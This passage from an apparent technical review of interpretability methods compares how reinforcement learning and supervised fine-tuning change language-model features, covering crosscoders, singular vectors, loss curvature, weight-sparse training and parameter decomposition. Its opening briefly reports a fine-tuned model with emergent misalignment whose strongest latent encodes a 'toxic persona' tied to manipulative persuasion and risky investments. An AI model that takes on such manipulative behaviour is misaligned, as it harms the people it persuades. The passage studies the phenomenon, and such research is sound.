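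One latent may also represent several features. In a model with emergent misalignment, the strongest latent responded to sexualized descriptions, role-play, manipulative persuasion, and cryptocurrency and risky investments. Kassem and colleagues call this a "toxic persona". As with the rank-one adapters, it could be one general feature or a mixture of several, and finding a single dominant latent doesn't show which.

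### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) offer the most direct comparison of feature changes under the two methods. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 47,000 mathematics problems, once with RL and once with supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's worked solutions. For each resulting model, they then trained a crosscoder on middle-layer activations from that model and its base.

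Each latent's score is the length of the fine-tuned model's vector divided by the combined length of both vectors, so 0.5 means that the latent is equally strong in the two models. Most latents scored close to 0.5 after either supervised fine-tuning or RL. Supervised fine-tuning produced a substantial number above 0.8 and some near zero, whereas RL produced few at either extreme. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same pattern. The results are histograms without counts, so they don't give a figure for feature-level sparsity.

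Shi, Han and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning creates many new features while RL mostly preserves the old ones. Their comparison is decent evidence that the supervised runs changed the activations more, but their crosscoders use the L1 penalty, which can make a strengthened feature look new. The supervised runs also used a learning rate 50 times that of the RL runs (5 × 10⁻⁵ against 10⁻⁶), so some of the contrast may come from larger updates.

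They also looked for latents behind the RL models' improvement on other subjects, using questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right. They kept latents whose average activation rose by at least 20% of the largest rise on each of five tasks, which left 50 in the smaller model and 16 in the larger one. Setting these latents to zero in the smaller RL model made it fail more than 40% of the selected questions in two of the tasks. But the RL model had answered all of these questions correctly, so any disturbance could only lower its score. We would need to compare this with the effect of zeroing random latents to know how much these particular ones matter.

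Du and colleagues give a rough count. They measured how each latent's mean activation changed across 13 checkpoints of a 1.5-billion-parameter model during RL on mathematics. At layer 27, near the output, only about ten latents changed substantially. The latents that RL strengthened mostly responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas and breaks between steps, while those it suppressed responded more to the content of the problem.

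Adding the strengthened directions to the base model raised the share of answers that were correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the RL model. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less. In this short run, a few latents were enough to reproduce most of RL's improvement, which was mainly in how the model presented its answers. In a longer run, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%.

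As of October 2026, no published study appears to report both coordinate sparsity and a count of changed features for the same update. Wu and colleagues come close, but they related coordinate sparsity to work on neuron activations and did not use a feature dictionary. If we combine results from different models, RL tends to change fewer weights and fewer features. This doesn't show that one causes the other, because a smaller update would probably lower both counts. A better test would compare updates of equal size that differ in coordinate sparsity, and count the changed features in each with the same dictionary.

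### Larger dictionaries split features

Suppose fine-tuning strengthens a single feature for French text. A dictionary with one latent for French would show one change, but a larger one with separate latents for French news, recipes and law would show three. Dividing the count by the size of the dictionary would correct for this only if every feature split into the same number of latents.

Some splits may reflect real distinctions in the model, but the training objective can also favour splitting where no such distinctions exist. In their survey of superposition, Shi, Li and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with only two features. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents achieved a lower loss than the best dictionary of two latents over a wide range of penalties.

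The objective also encourages absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a general one. Suppose "begins with S" and "is the word *short*" are perpendicular features, each with a value of 1. The crosscoder's penalty would be 2 if two latents were active, but √2, or about 1.41, if one latent pointed along the sum of both directions. The general latent therefore stays inactive on "short".

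Chanin and colleagues found that a latent for the word "short" in Gemma 2 2B had absorbed part of the feature for words starting with S. Deleting this latent at that word removed much of the model's information about the word's first letter. If fine-tuning changed how the model represents the letter S, every latent that had absorbed part of that feature could appear to have changed too.

It is also unclear at what level of detail features should be counted. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. Its 2,304 latents explained 55% of the variance in those directions, with about four latents used for each direction. A change in one of these broader latents could therefore appear as changes in many of the original latents.

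One remedy is to train a nested dictionary, in which the first few latents must reconstruct the activations on their own before finer ones add detail. We can then count features at several levels of detail, but as Shi, Li and colleagues point out, the training imposes the hierarchy, so finding it doesn't show that the model uses it. Proponents of parameter decomposition, covered later, claim that its components avoid splitting.

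### Dictionaries differ between runs

Rotating a model and its dictionary together leaves the count unchanged, but retraining the dictionary may change it. Leask and colleagues trained two dictionaries of 3,072 latents on the same activations from different random starting points. For 94% of the latents in the first, the second contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The other 6%, about 180 latents, had no such match. Comparing a dictionary trained before fine-tuning with one trained afterwards, and counting the latents without a match, could therefore show about 180 changed features in a model that hadn't changed. Du and colleagues found only about ten substantial changes, which this much noise would hide.

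A shared dictionary removes this error, but another training run could still divide the same change among different latents. This problem also affects a result from Shi, Han and colleagues, who trained a separate crosscoder for each of five checkpoints and found that the 50 most distinctive RL latents hardly overlapped from one checkpoint to the next. They interpret this as continual change during RL, but they warn elsewhere in the paper that latents from separately trained crosscoders don't correspond. If few latents are strongly specific to the RL model, small errors could also change which ones rank in the top 50.

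One remedy is to train several dictionaries and report how much the count varies. Another is to count something more stable than single latents. According to Shi, Li and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents tend to lie in subspaces that different dictionary training runs reproduce. If fine-tuning changes activations within a plane, two such runs might learn different directions in that plane but both show a two-dimensional change.

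A sensible description doesn't show that a latent is real. In an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues, people looked for patterns in sets of sentences that most strongly activated a given direction in the language model BERT. They saw one in 82% of the sets for random directions and 80% of the sets for the model's own coordinates, compared with 14% of random sets of sentences.

### Changes inherited from earlier layers

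A changed activation in one layer may come from changed weights in an earlier one. For a weight matrix W with input x, using 0 for before fine-tuning and 1 for afterwards, the total change in the output is

W₁x₁ − W₀x₀ = ΔWx₀ + W₁(x₁ − x₀).

The first term is the effect of changing this matrix, and the second is the effect of the changed input. Suppose the matrix is a single weight of 2 that fine-tuning doesn't change, so ΔW is zero. If changes in earlier layers raise its input from 1 to 1.5, its output still rises from 2 to 3.

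All the studies above measured the total change. Du and colleagues found that the largest change in a latent's mean activation rose from 0.013 at layer 6 to 0.060 at layer 27, and concluded that RL concentrates its changes near the output. But small changes throughout the network could accumulate to produce the same increase. This is plausible because nearly every layer had a similar share of changed weights in the RL models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined.

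We can separate the two effects by giving the fine-tuned layer the original model's activations as input. The input is then unchanged, so the second term disappears and only ΔWx₀ remains. The same method works for a whole transformer block if we run the original and fine-tuned versions on the same input. Counting features in the remaining difference would bring us closer to counting the features changed by one part of the update.

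### The effect of the text and the threshold

Even with a fixed dictionary, the count depends on the text used for measurement and the threshold for counting a feature as changed. About 40% of the chat-only latents in Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder were active mainly on the tokens that mark the boundaries of user and model turns. Measuring the same two models on ordinary web pages would have missed most of this change. Du and colleagues trained their dictionary on activations from the last token of each prompt, so its latents may not represent features that matter only while the model is writing an answer.

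Researchers also use different scores and cut-offs. If a latent's base vector points in the same direction as its fine-tuned vector and is 22% as long, the latent scores 0.82 on Shi, Han and colleagues' measure, above the 0.8 they treat as strongly specific. The same latent scores 0.89 on Minder and colleagues' measure, just below their cut-off for a fine-tuned-only latent.

Averages can also hide changes. If a latent was active on half of the prompts before fine-tuning and on the other half afterwards, its mean activation would stay the same, so Du and colleagues' measure would show no change.

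A count of changed features depends on the dictionary, dataset and threshold used. Comparing the counts for two updates with all three held fixed is more reliable than quoting either count alone. Shi, Han and colleagues did this by training one crosscoder on the base, supervised and RL models together. Far more latents were still specific to the supervised model than to the RL model, although the L1 penalty and the difference in learning rates also affect that comparison.

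## Can singular vectors, loss curvature or sparse training supply a better basis?

Feature dictionaries come from a network's activations. Other candidate bases come from the weight matrix or the curvature of the loss, and some researchers train networks so that the axes in which the weights are stored are already meaningful. For a basis to support a claim such as "this update changed only that part of the network", the update must have only a few large coefficients in that basis, and each basis direction must correspond to something the network does.

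### Singular vectors of the pretrained matrix

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, from strongest to weakest:

W = σ₁p₁q₁ᵀ + σ₂p₂q₂ᵀ + …

The read directions qᵢ are unit vectors perpendicular to each other, and so are the write directions pᵢ. The singular value σᵢ is the factor by which W stretches a vector along qᵢ. Computing all this requires only W, not data.

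The coefficients of an update in this basis are pᵢᵀΔWqⱼ, which have the same form as virtual weights. For a small update, a coefficient with i = j changes a singular value, while the other coefficients rotate the singular vectors. The rotation is larger when the singular values are closer together. Suppose W has 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and fine-tuning adds 0.2 in the top-right corner. The leading read direction turns by about 4 degrees. If the diagonal is 3 and 2.9 instead, the same update turns it by about 33 degrees.

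Rotating a model rotates its singular vectors too, so the angle between an old singular vector and a new one doesn't depend on the axes used to store the weights. This is an advantage over counting changed weights.

Zhu and colleagues measured the angles between the subspaces spanned by the leading singular vectors before and after fine-tuning, and the change in the singular values. RL rotated the leading subspaces only slightly and left the singular values almost the same. Supervised fine-tuning changed both much more. In one comparison, the two methods started from the same 14-billion-parameter model and reached similar accuracy in mathematics. The leading subspaces also stayed nearly fixed in models trained by RL to use tools and in models trained by preference optimization.

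The size of the updates could account for much of this difference. A theorem that Zhu and colleagues use limits the sine of the rotation to ‖ΔW‖/γ, where ‖ΔW‖ is the largest factor by which the update stretches any vector and γ is the gap between the last singular value inside the subspace and the first one outside it. Halving the update therefore halves the limit. Two models with the same accuracy can have updates of different sizes, so we would need to rescale one update to match the other before attributing the difference to the directions of the updates.

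Zhu and colleagues also looked at individual weights. They rebuilt each pretrained matrix from only its leading singular components and called the largest entries of the rebuilt matrix "principal weights". RL changed these less often than chance would predict, and those it did change mostly had small values in the original matrix. Rounding could produce the same pattern, because bfloat16 hides small changes to large weights. Which weights count as principal also depends on the axes in which the matrix is stored, because each one is a single matrix entry.

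Training only selected weights gave more direct evidence. Of the selections tried, RL learned most slowly when it trained only the half of the weights with the highest principal scores. A run that froze only the principal weights that were not also small, and trained the remaining 70% or so, closely followed the full run and reached comparable accuracy. A variant of LoRA that starts its adapters along the leading singular directions did no better than ordinary LoRA in RL, and often collapsed at higher learning rates. These results suggest that the leading directions are poorly suited to RL updates, but they don't show what any one direction does.

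### New directions from low-rank adapters

One kind of singular vector, the intruder dimension, has a measured effect on behaviour. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the strongest singular vectors of fine-tuned matrices with all those of the pretrained matrices. They called a fine-tuned singular vector an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity to every pretrained one was below a chosen threshold.

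LoRA models had many intruders among the ten strongest singular vectors of each matrix, while fully fine-tuned models had almost none. The study covered LLaMA2-7B trained on code or mathematics and RoBERTa-base, a much smaller model, trained on six classification tasks. Intruders became rarer at high adapter ranks and disappeared at rank 2,048 in the mathematics model.

An intruder can lie within the space that the pretrained matrix uses. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector spread equally over 4,096 perpendicular directions has a cosine similarity of 1/64 to each. The pretrained singular vectors can therefore describe an intruder exactly, but only with many coefficients.

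To test what intruders do, Shuttleworth and colleagues multiplied only the strongest intruder's singular value in each matrix by a factor λ. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on text like the pretraining data. In a LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics, setting λ to 0.3 removed 33.3% of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. In a RoBERTa model, setting λ to 0.7 removed 33.2% of the forgetting and did not change accuracy. Weakening pretrained singular vectors of similar strength made forgetting worse.

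This is good evidence that intruders cause some of the damage from LoRA, and that their full strength isn't necessary for the new task. But the experiment weakened one direction in every matrix at once. It separates a harmful part of the update from the rest without showing which features that part affects.

### Why singular vectors can't list features

Singular vectors can match features. Suppose a matrix multiplies the four perpendicular features u₁ to u₄ from the earlier example by 4, 3, 2 and 1. Its singular vectors are then exactly those features, apart from their signs. But the matrix in the earlier example is 2 times the identity matrix. It doubles every vector, so any four perpendicular directions are a valid set of singular vectors, and the SVD gives no reason to choose the features over the stored axes.

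No valid set of singular vectors can give every feature in superposition its own direction. The read directions in an SVD are eigenvectors of the symmetric matrix WᵀW, so they can always be chosen to be perpendicular, and the number with non-zero singular values equals the rank of W. Features in superposition outnumber the dimensions, so they can't all be perpendicular. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has at most 4,096 singular pairs, so it can't have a separate one for each of 40,000 features.

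An update's singular vectors need not match its features, as the pentagon of five features in a plane shows. Suppose a 2 × 2 update is the sum of f·fᵀ over the five features f, with the feature at 0° counted twice. The matrix then has 3.5 and 2.5 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its first singular vector is horizontal and matches the feature at 0°, but its second is vertical and matches none of the other four.

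If fine-tuning strengthens only the feature at 72° by adding ε·f·fᵀ, all four coefficients of the update in the singular basis are non-zero: 0.095ε, 0.294ε, 0.294ε and 0.905ε.

### Curvature of the loss

The SVD ranks directions by how strongly a matrix acts along them, whether or not the network's predictions depend on them. Curvature measures that dependence. Near a local minimum of the loss, changing the weights by Δθ raises the loss by about ½ΔθᵀHΔθ, where the Hessian H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. A direction has high curvature if a small step along it raises the loss a lot.

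For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, H has about 281 trillion entries, too many to compute. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, use an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which works as follows:

1. As before, the gradient of the loss on one token is δxᵀ, with input x and sensitivity δ.
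2. A standard substitute for the Hessian, the Fisher information matrix, averages products of two gradient entries, such as (δ_a x_b)(δ_c x_d), over many tokens.
3. K-FAC replaces that average with the average of δ_aδ_c multiplied by the average of x_bx_d, as if inputs and sensitivities were unrelated.
4. This leaves two matrices to store. A is the average of xxᵀ, and G is the average of δδᵀ. Together they have about 34 million entries.

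The basis consists of the rank-one matrices s·rᵀ, where s is an eigenvector of G and r is an eigenvector of A. If their eigenvalues are λ and μ, the estimated curvature along s·rᵀ is λμ. An update ΔW has coefficient c = sᵀΔWr along this direction, and that component raises the loss by about ½λμc². For example, if G has eigenvalues 4 and 1 and A has eigenvalues 9 and 1, the four curvatures are 36, 4, 9 and 1. A coefficient of 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.18 along the direction with curvature 36 and by about 0.005 along the direction with curvature 1.

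The matrix A is, up to scale, the covariance C that ROME uses to choose its read direction.

### Memorization in the flat directions

Merullo and colleagues used about 20 million tokens to compute this basis for the MLP matrices of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. They wanted to separate the weights used to recite memorized text from those used more generally. To identify memorized passages, they gave the model 64 tokens from its training data and checked whether it reproduced the next 48 exactly.

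Earlier work had linked memorized examples to high curvature, but Merullo and colleagues expected memorization to be linked to low curvature when curvature is averaged over a whole dataset. Suppose each of 1,000 memorized passages has a curvature of 100 along its own private direction and zero along the others'. Averaged over all 1,000 passages, the curvature along each private direction is 0.1. A shared direction with a curvature of 1 on every passage has an average of 1, which is higher than that of any private direction.

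The activations were consistent with this. At the input to the MLP in layer 22, the half of the eigenvectors with the lowest curvature responded 23.1% more strongly to memorized text than to ordinary text. The 10% with the highest curvature responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text. The strength of response to ordinary text followed the order of the curvature bands. Singular vectors separated the two kinds of text in a few places but didn't show this ordering.

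Merullo and colleagues then edited the model. They wrote each matrix in the curvature basis, kept the highest-curvature coefficients up to a chosen share of the total, and set the rest to zero. This suppressed the text to be forgotten about as well as BalancedSubnet, a method that trains on examples of that text. The curvature edit also removed far more of the memorized text that neither method had targeted, and it left the model better at predicting ordinary text than BalancedSubnet did.

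The edit consistently damaged arithmetic and the recall of facts. The model could still answer questions from a passage in the prompt, and its logical reasoning held up or sometimes improved. Tasks whose inputs produced stronger responses along the deleted directions tended to lose more accuracy. Merullo and colleagues infer that arithmetic and recall rely on specialized directions that the model uses for little else. Another possibility is that both need precise outputs, so they suffer more from the combined error of deleting many weak components.

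These results connect broad bands of the curvature basis with broad kinds of behaviour. They don't show that any single s·rᵀ performs one function, and superposition is again a reason to doubt that one does. The eigenvectors of A are perpendicular, so in a plane there are only two for the pentagon's five features. If all five features are equally common and vary independently, A is a multiple of the identity matrix and doesn't favour any direction. The basis also depends on the text used to estimate A and G, so adding more mathematical text to the sample could change an update's coefficients in it.

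Merullo and colleagues decomposed pretrained weights rather than updates. Zhu and colleagues claim that RL updates tend to follow directions of low curvature, but they used principal weights as a proxy because measuring curvature directly required too much compute. If both accounts are right, RL on mathematics would mostly change the flat directions that Merullo and colleagues associate with arithmetic and recall. Computing sᵀΔWr for a published RL model would test this directly.

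### Assuming one weight vector per feature

Some theoretical work starts from the features and defines the weights to match. In *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) propose that supervised fine-tuning on one task can make a model worse at others because narrow training data cause related features to merge, which increases interference on general text. They introduce the virtual sparse weight hypothesis to connect this explanation to the weights.

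The hypothesis treats a layer as a single linear map M and splits it into channels, one for each feature. Each channel reads along its feature's direction and writes a vector to the output. Chen and colleagues use "virtual weight" for the row of numbers that reads exactly one feature, unlike a row of the real matrix, which in their account handles several. Elsewhere in this discussion, the term means the strength of a connection between two features.

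They prove that such a split always exists. Let F be the matrix whose columns are the feature directions, and suppose that these span the whole space. Then

M = [M(FFᵀ)⁻¹F] · Fᵀ,

because the FFᵀ terms cancel. The right-hand factor reads the features and the bracketed factor writes the results. The proof holds for every M and every F that spans the space, so it can't tell us whether F contains the features that the network actually uses.

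With the pentagon, FFᵀ is 2.5 times the identity matrix. Suppose M doubles its input. If channel i reads fᵢᵀx and writes 0.8 times that number along fᵢ, the five outputs add up to 2x. Rotating all five directions by 10 degrees gives a different dictionary that reproduces M just as well.

The split isn't unique either, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, so the number of channels an update changes depends on which split we choose. Suppose fine-tuning adds ε·g·f₁ᵀ to M. We can assign the whole change to channel 1 by adding εg to what it writes. But the five directions of the pentagon sum to zero, so f₁ = −(f₂ + f₃ + f₄ + f₅), and we can instead leave channel 1 unchanged and subtract εg from what each of the other four writes. The bracketed formula changes all five channels.

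Chen and colleagues tested AEGIS, a training method that penalizes shifts in the model's preference between the correct token and its competitors on a varied set of general text. They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning and six other methods across three model families and 14 tasks. After training on grade-school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 73.9% with AEGIS and 71.4% with ordinary fine-tuning, which used the same general text. Its average accuracy on 44 other benchmarks was 68.3% with AEGIS and 66.8% with ordinary fine-tuning.

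In the mathematics run, AEGIS also reduced the number of cases in which the original model scored the correct token above a competitor but the fine-tuned model reversed the order, from 2.32 million to 1.55 million. This supports the method, but AEGIS works on output scores and final activations and doesn't need the virtual rows. Keeping a model's outputs close to the original on general text could reduce forgetting whether or not merged features are the cause. The main experiments don't measure virtual weights or count the features that an update changed.

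### Training a network to use few weights

Another approach is to train the network with sparse weights. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After each optimizer step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. They also limited how many activations could be non-zero at once.

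This training favours features that lie along the stored axes. Connecting u₂ to u₃ took 16 non-zero weights in the earlier example, but would take only one if both features lay along axes. A network with a strict limit on non-zero weights can therefore fit in more connections between features when they lie along the axes.

Gao and colleagues looked for circuits using 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a single or double quotation mark should close a string. For each task, they removed as many parts of the network as they could while keeping the loss below a target, replacing each removed activation with its average value. The resulting circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with a similar pretraining loss. The quotation-mark circuit used two neurons in the first layer, one that detected quotation marks and one that distinguished the two types.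 A later attention head copied the type from the opening mark to the point where the string had to close.

Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. For a fixed model size, making the weights sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improved this trade-off, but they were still hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

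Gao and colleagues also tried to use a weight-sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained "bridges" that convert the dense model's activations at each layer into the sparse model's and back. The bridges were trained to preserve the predictions when a computation started in one model and finished in the other. By changing an interpretable activation in the sparse model and converting the change back, they could shift the dense model's behaviour in the expected direction. They describe these results as preliminary.

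Coordinate sparsity is still uninformative for an ordinary model. It counts the zeros in ΔW, whereas in a weight-sparse model the matrix W itself is mostly zeros. If RL leaves 80% of a dense matrix unchanged, the fine-tuned matrix is still dense, and each changed weight can still contribute to connections between many features. The zeros in ΔW also come largely from rounding, not from a limit on the number of connections. A bridge doesn't help, because it translates activations and doesn't make the dense model's individual weights interpretable.

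## How does parameter decomposition search for a network's own components?

Parameter decomposition writes a network's weights as a sum of pieces and uses the network's behaviour on data to decide what the pieces should be. If θ is the list of all the weights, then

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C,

where each P is a parameter component, a vector with one entry for every weight in the network. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, set three criteria for the components:

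- Faithfulness: they add up to the original weights.
- Minimality: on any one input, as few of them as possible are needed to reproduce the network's output.
- Simplicity: each one spans as few matrices, and has as low a rank, as possible.

They call components that meet all three criteria the network's mechanisms. Meeting only two of the criteria is easy. A single component containing the whole network is faithful, and every input needs only that one component, but it is as complex as the network. A separate component for each stored weight is faithful and very simple, but most inputs would need nearly all of them.

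For the matrix that doubles the four features u₁ to u₄, the SVD gave no reason to prefer the features over the stored axes, because both split the matrix into four perpendicular rank-one pieces. Minimality can give a reason because it depends on the inputs as well as the matrix. Suppose that only one feature is active on each input. If the input is u₁, the split along features needs only the piece 2u₁u₁ᵀ, because the other three multiply the input by zero. The split along the stored axes needs all four pieces, because every entry of u₁ is ½.

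### Components that cross neurons, heads and layers

A component has an entry for every weight, so it can span multiple neurons, attention heads and layers. The piece 2u₁u₁ᵀ has 0.5 in all 16 positions, although the matrix it belongs to has only four non-zero weights. The off-diagonal entries cancel when we add the four pieces.

Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that has learned that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact might belong to many neurons in several layers, but together they form one vector in weight space. Changing the weights along that vector should change the output on inputs where the network uses the fact, and removing the vector should make no difference on all other inputs.

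Components can also act on features in superposition. Unlike singular vectors, they don't have to be perpendicular, and a matrix can have more of them than its rank. Braun and colleagues still expect the total number of components to be smaller than the number of weights in the network.

Parameter decomposition assumes that a network's mechanisms add together in weight space, an assumption Braun and colleagues call parameter linearity. Theoretical constructions of computation in superposition approximately satisfy it, but whether large trained networks do is an open empirical question.

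### A loophole in the criteria

A decomposition can meet the criteria and still be meaningless. Suppose we train 99 small networks, each an expert at one task that the original can do, without regard to how the original does it. We then define a hundredth component as the original weights minus the sum of the other 99. The 100 components add up to θ, and a single expert is enough to reproduce the output on any input, but the experts are unrelated to the original's mechanisms.

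To exclude such cases, Braun and colleagues also require that the output stay the same when we remove the components an input doesn't need, in any combination and by any amount. The fake decomposition fails this test because keeping the right expert and half of the hundredth component mixes unrelated weights. But 100 components can be switched on and off in about 10³⁰ ways, so nobody can check them all. The methods below differ mainly in how they approximate this test.

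### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

Braun and colleagues' own method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), starts with random components and improves them by gradient descent. Each training step works as follows:

1. Run the original network on a batch of inputs and estimate how much each component matters to each output.
2. Keep the components with the highest estimates and discard the rest for this step.
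3. Run the network again, using only the sum of the components that remain, and compare its output with the original output.
4. Adjust the components to lower a total of three losses, one for each criterion.

The first step's estimate, called an attribution, uses the same first-order formula as the earlier estimate for fine-tuning updates, with the component in place of the update. For each output o, APD computes Σ (∂f_o/∂θᵢ) · P_c,i over all weights i, which approximates the effect of removing component c, with the sign reversed. It then takes the root mean square of these sums over the outputs. If removing a component would change a network's two outputs by about 0.3 and −0.4, its attribution is about 0.35.

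In the second step, APD keeps a fixed number of components per batch, so some inputs can use more than others. The researcher chooses that number in advance.

The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between θ and the sum of the components. The minimality loss is the difference between the two outputs in the third step. The simplicity loss adds up |σ|ᵖ over the singular values σ of the components in use, with p at most 1, which favours low-rank components. With p = 1, a component with singular values of 1 and 1 has a simplicity loss of 2, while a rank-one component with the same sum of squares has a loss of √2, or about 1.41.

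The second and third losses are based on finding the shortest description of what the network does on one input. We could describe this by listing the components in use. Identifying each one among C components takes log₂C bits, and recording its effect takes another α bits per rank, where α is the precision with which we record it.

This gives a rule for when to merge two rank-one pieces. Suppose there are 1,024 components, so identifying one takes 10 bits, and α is 8. Two pieces are both active on 50 inputs, and exactly one of them is active on another 50. Listing them separately takes 50 × 36 + 50 × 18 = 2,700 bits. Merging them into one component of rank two takes 100 × 26 = 2,600 bits, so they should be merged. If both were active on only 40 of the 100 inputs and exactly one on the other 60, listing them separately would take 2,520 bits, which is fewer than merging takes.

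The number of components depends on α, which the researcher chooses, just as the number of features depends on the size of the dictionary. When α is zero, everything merges into one component, and as α grows, every component ends up with rank one.

### Stochastic parameter decomposition

APD requires a lot of computing resources because every component is as large as the network. One hundred components for a model with seven billion weights would contain 700 billion numbers. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a method, SPD, that requires fewer resources and doesn't depend on choosing the number of active components or on first-order estimates.

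SPD splits each matrix into rank-one subcomponents,

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_Cv_Cᵀ,

where v is a read direction and u a write direction. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a subcomponent takes 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Every piece is already as simple as possible, so SPD doesn't need a simplicity loss. The price is that any mechanism with a higher rank, or in more than one matrix, comes out in pieces, and researchers have to group the pieces afterwards by finding which ones are active on the same inputs.

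Each subcomponent has a causal importance, g, which measures how necessary it is on a given input. The subcomponent has to stay at full strength when g = 1, and we can remove it entirely when g = 0. A separate, very small neural network for each subcomponent predicts g from how far the matrix's input extends along the read direction v.

SPD then multiplies each subcomponent by a random mask

m = g + (1 − g) · r,

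where r is drawn evenly from the range 0 to 1. If g is 0.3 and r is 0.5, the mask is 0.65. A subcomponent with g = 1 always keeps its full strength, while one with g = 0 can have any strength between nothing and full. The total loss has four parts:

- the mean squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents
- the difference between the original output and the output of the network with all its matrices masked
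- the same difference with only one matrix masked at a time, which is less noisy
- the sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents, which penalizes high importance

The last part pushes every g towards zero. As g falls, the range of masks widens, and if the network needs the subcomponent, some of those masks damage the output. The second and third parts then push g back up. Over many steps, the random masks sample the combinations that the stricter condition covers, but they may rarely include the worst ones, which later work on language models searches for deliberately.

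Random masks also make the loophole hard to exploit. A filler component avoids the penalty only if its g is near zero, but then the masks keep switching it partly on, which spoils the output. Splitting one necessary subcomponent into two doubles the penalty, because both halves are necessary and each has a g of about 1.

### Local loss landscape decomposition

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, also look for directions in weight space, but they do it by decomposing gradients. For each input, they measure how far the network's output is from a baseline output and take the gradient of that measure with respect to the weights. They then look for a set of low-rank directions such that each input's gradient is a weighted sum of only a few of them.

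Suppose a network with three weights has the gradients (1, 0, 2), (2, 0, 4) and (0, 3, 0) on three inputs. Two directions, (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 0), are enough to reconstruct all three gradients, and each gradient uses only one of them. Christensen and Smith (2025) point out in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* that this method reconstructs gradients instead of weights, so its directions don't have to add up to θ. The directions can also have a rank above one.

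The directions describe how the output responds to small changes in the weights, but a gradient can mislead about larger ones, as in the earlier example of a neuron just below its ReLU threshold. Bushnaq and colleagues contrast this local approximation with SPD, which removes pieces of the network and checks the output directly.

### Recovering five features in two dimensions

To test whether a decomposition is right, we need a network whose mechanisms we already know. Braun and colleagues and Bushnaq and colleagues both used the small network from Elhage and colleagues that stores five features in a plane. A 2 × 5 matrix W compresses the five input values into two numbers, and the output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b). If the columns of W have length one, the matrix is

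row 1: (1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309)
row 2: (0, 0.951, 0.588, −0.588, −0.951)

The expected components are the five columns. The component for the second feature, for example, is

row 1: (0, 0.309, 0, 0, 0)
row 2: (0, 0.951, 0, 0, 0)

One component multiplies the second input value by the second feature's direction in the plane. Each of the five components has rank one, and they add up to W.

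Suppose the second feature has the value 1 and the others are absent. The full matrix maps this input to the point (0.309, 0.951), and multiplying by Wᵀ gives 0.309, 1, 0.309, −0.809 and −0.809. With a bias of −0.309 on every output, the ReLU leaves 0, 0.691, 0, 0 and 0. The second component alone gives 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0 before the bias, and the same final output. Adding back any fraction of the other four components doesn't change that output, because their contributions are at most 0.309 and the bias and the ReLU remove them.

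Some inputs need a component whose feature is absent. If the first and third features are both 1, interference makes this network output 0.309 for the second feature and zero for everything else. That output is wrong, but a faithful description of the network has to reproduce it, so it needs the second component. In the experiments, each feature was active 5% of the time, so two or more were active together on about 2% of inputs.

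The next table compares the learned components with the true columns. The cosine similarity measures how closely their directions match, and the length ratio is 1 if they have the same length. Both are averages over the features.

| Network | Method | Cosine similarity | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | APD | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 0.993 |
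| 40 features, 10 dimensions | APD | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 1.010 |

Both methods found the right directions, but APD's components were about 7 to 11% too short, which resembles the shrinkage in sparse autoencoders. APD's simplicity loss falls whenever a singular value falls, so it favors small components as well as low-rank ones. Braun and colleagues suspect that this loss conflicts with the minimality loss. SPD penalizes a subcomponent's importance g rather than its size. If g settles at 0.95, the masks can weaken the subcomponent by up to 5%, but its weights don't shrink.

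SPD used five of the 20 subcomponents that Bushnaq and colleagues gave it, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. An SVD would have given only two pieces, and most inputs would have required both.

APD was hard to get working on this network. Braun and colleagues describe training in two dimensions as "very brittle", and they had to compute the attributions from the components' own network instead of from the original. They think strong interference between features in such a small space caused these problems, and they had fewer of them with larger toy models.

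This test is easy in one respect, because each input feature lies on its own axis and so anyone could read the correct components off the columns of the stored matrix.

### Why an inserted identity matrix gives two components

Bushnaq and colleagues made the test harder by inserting a 2 × 2 identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, between the network's two steps. All five features pass through this matrix in the same way. A method that describes features would find five features there, but the matrix performs only one operation, of rank two.

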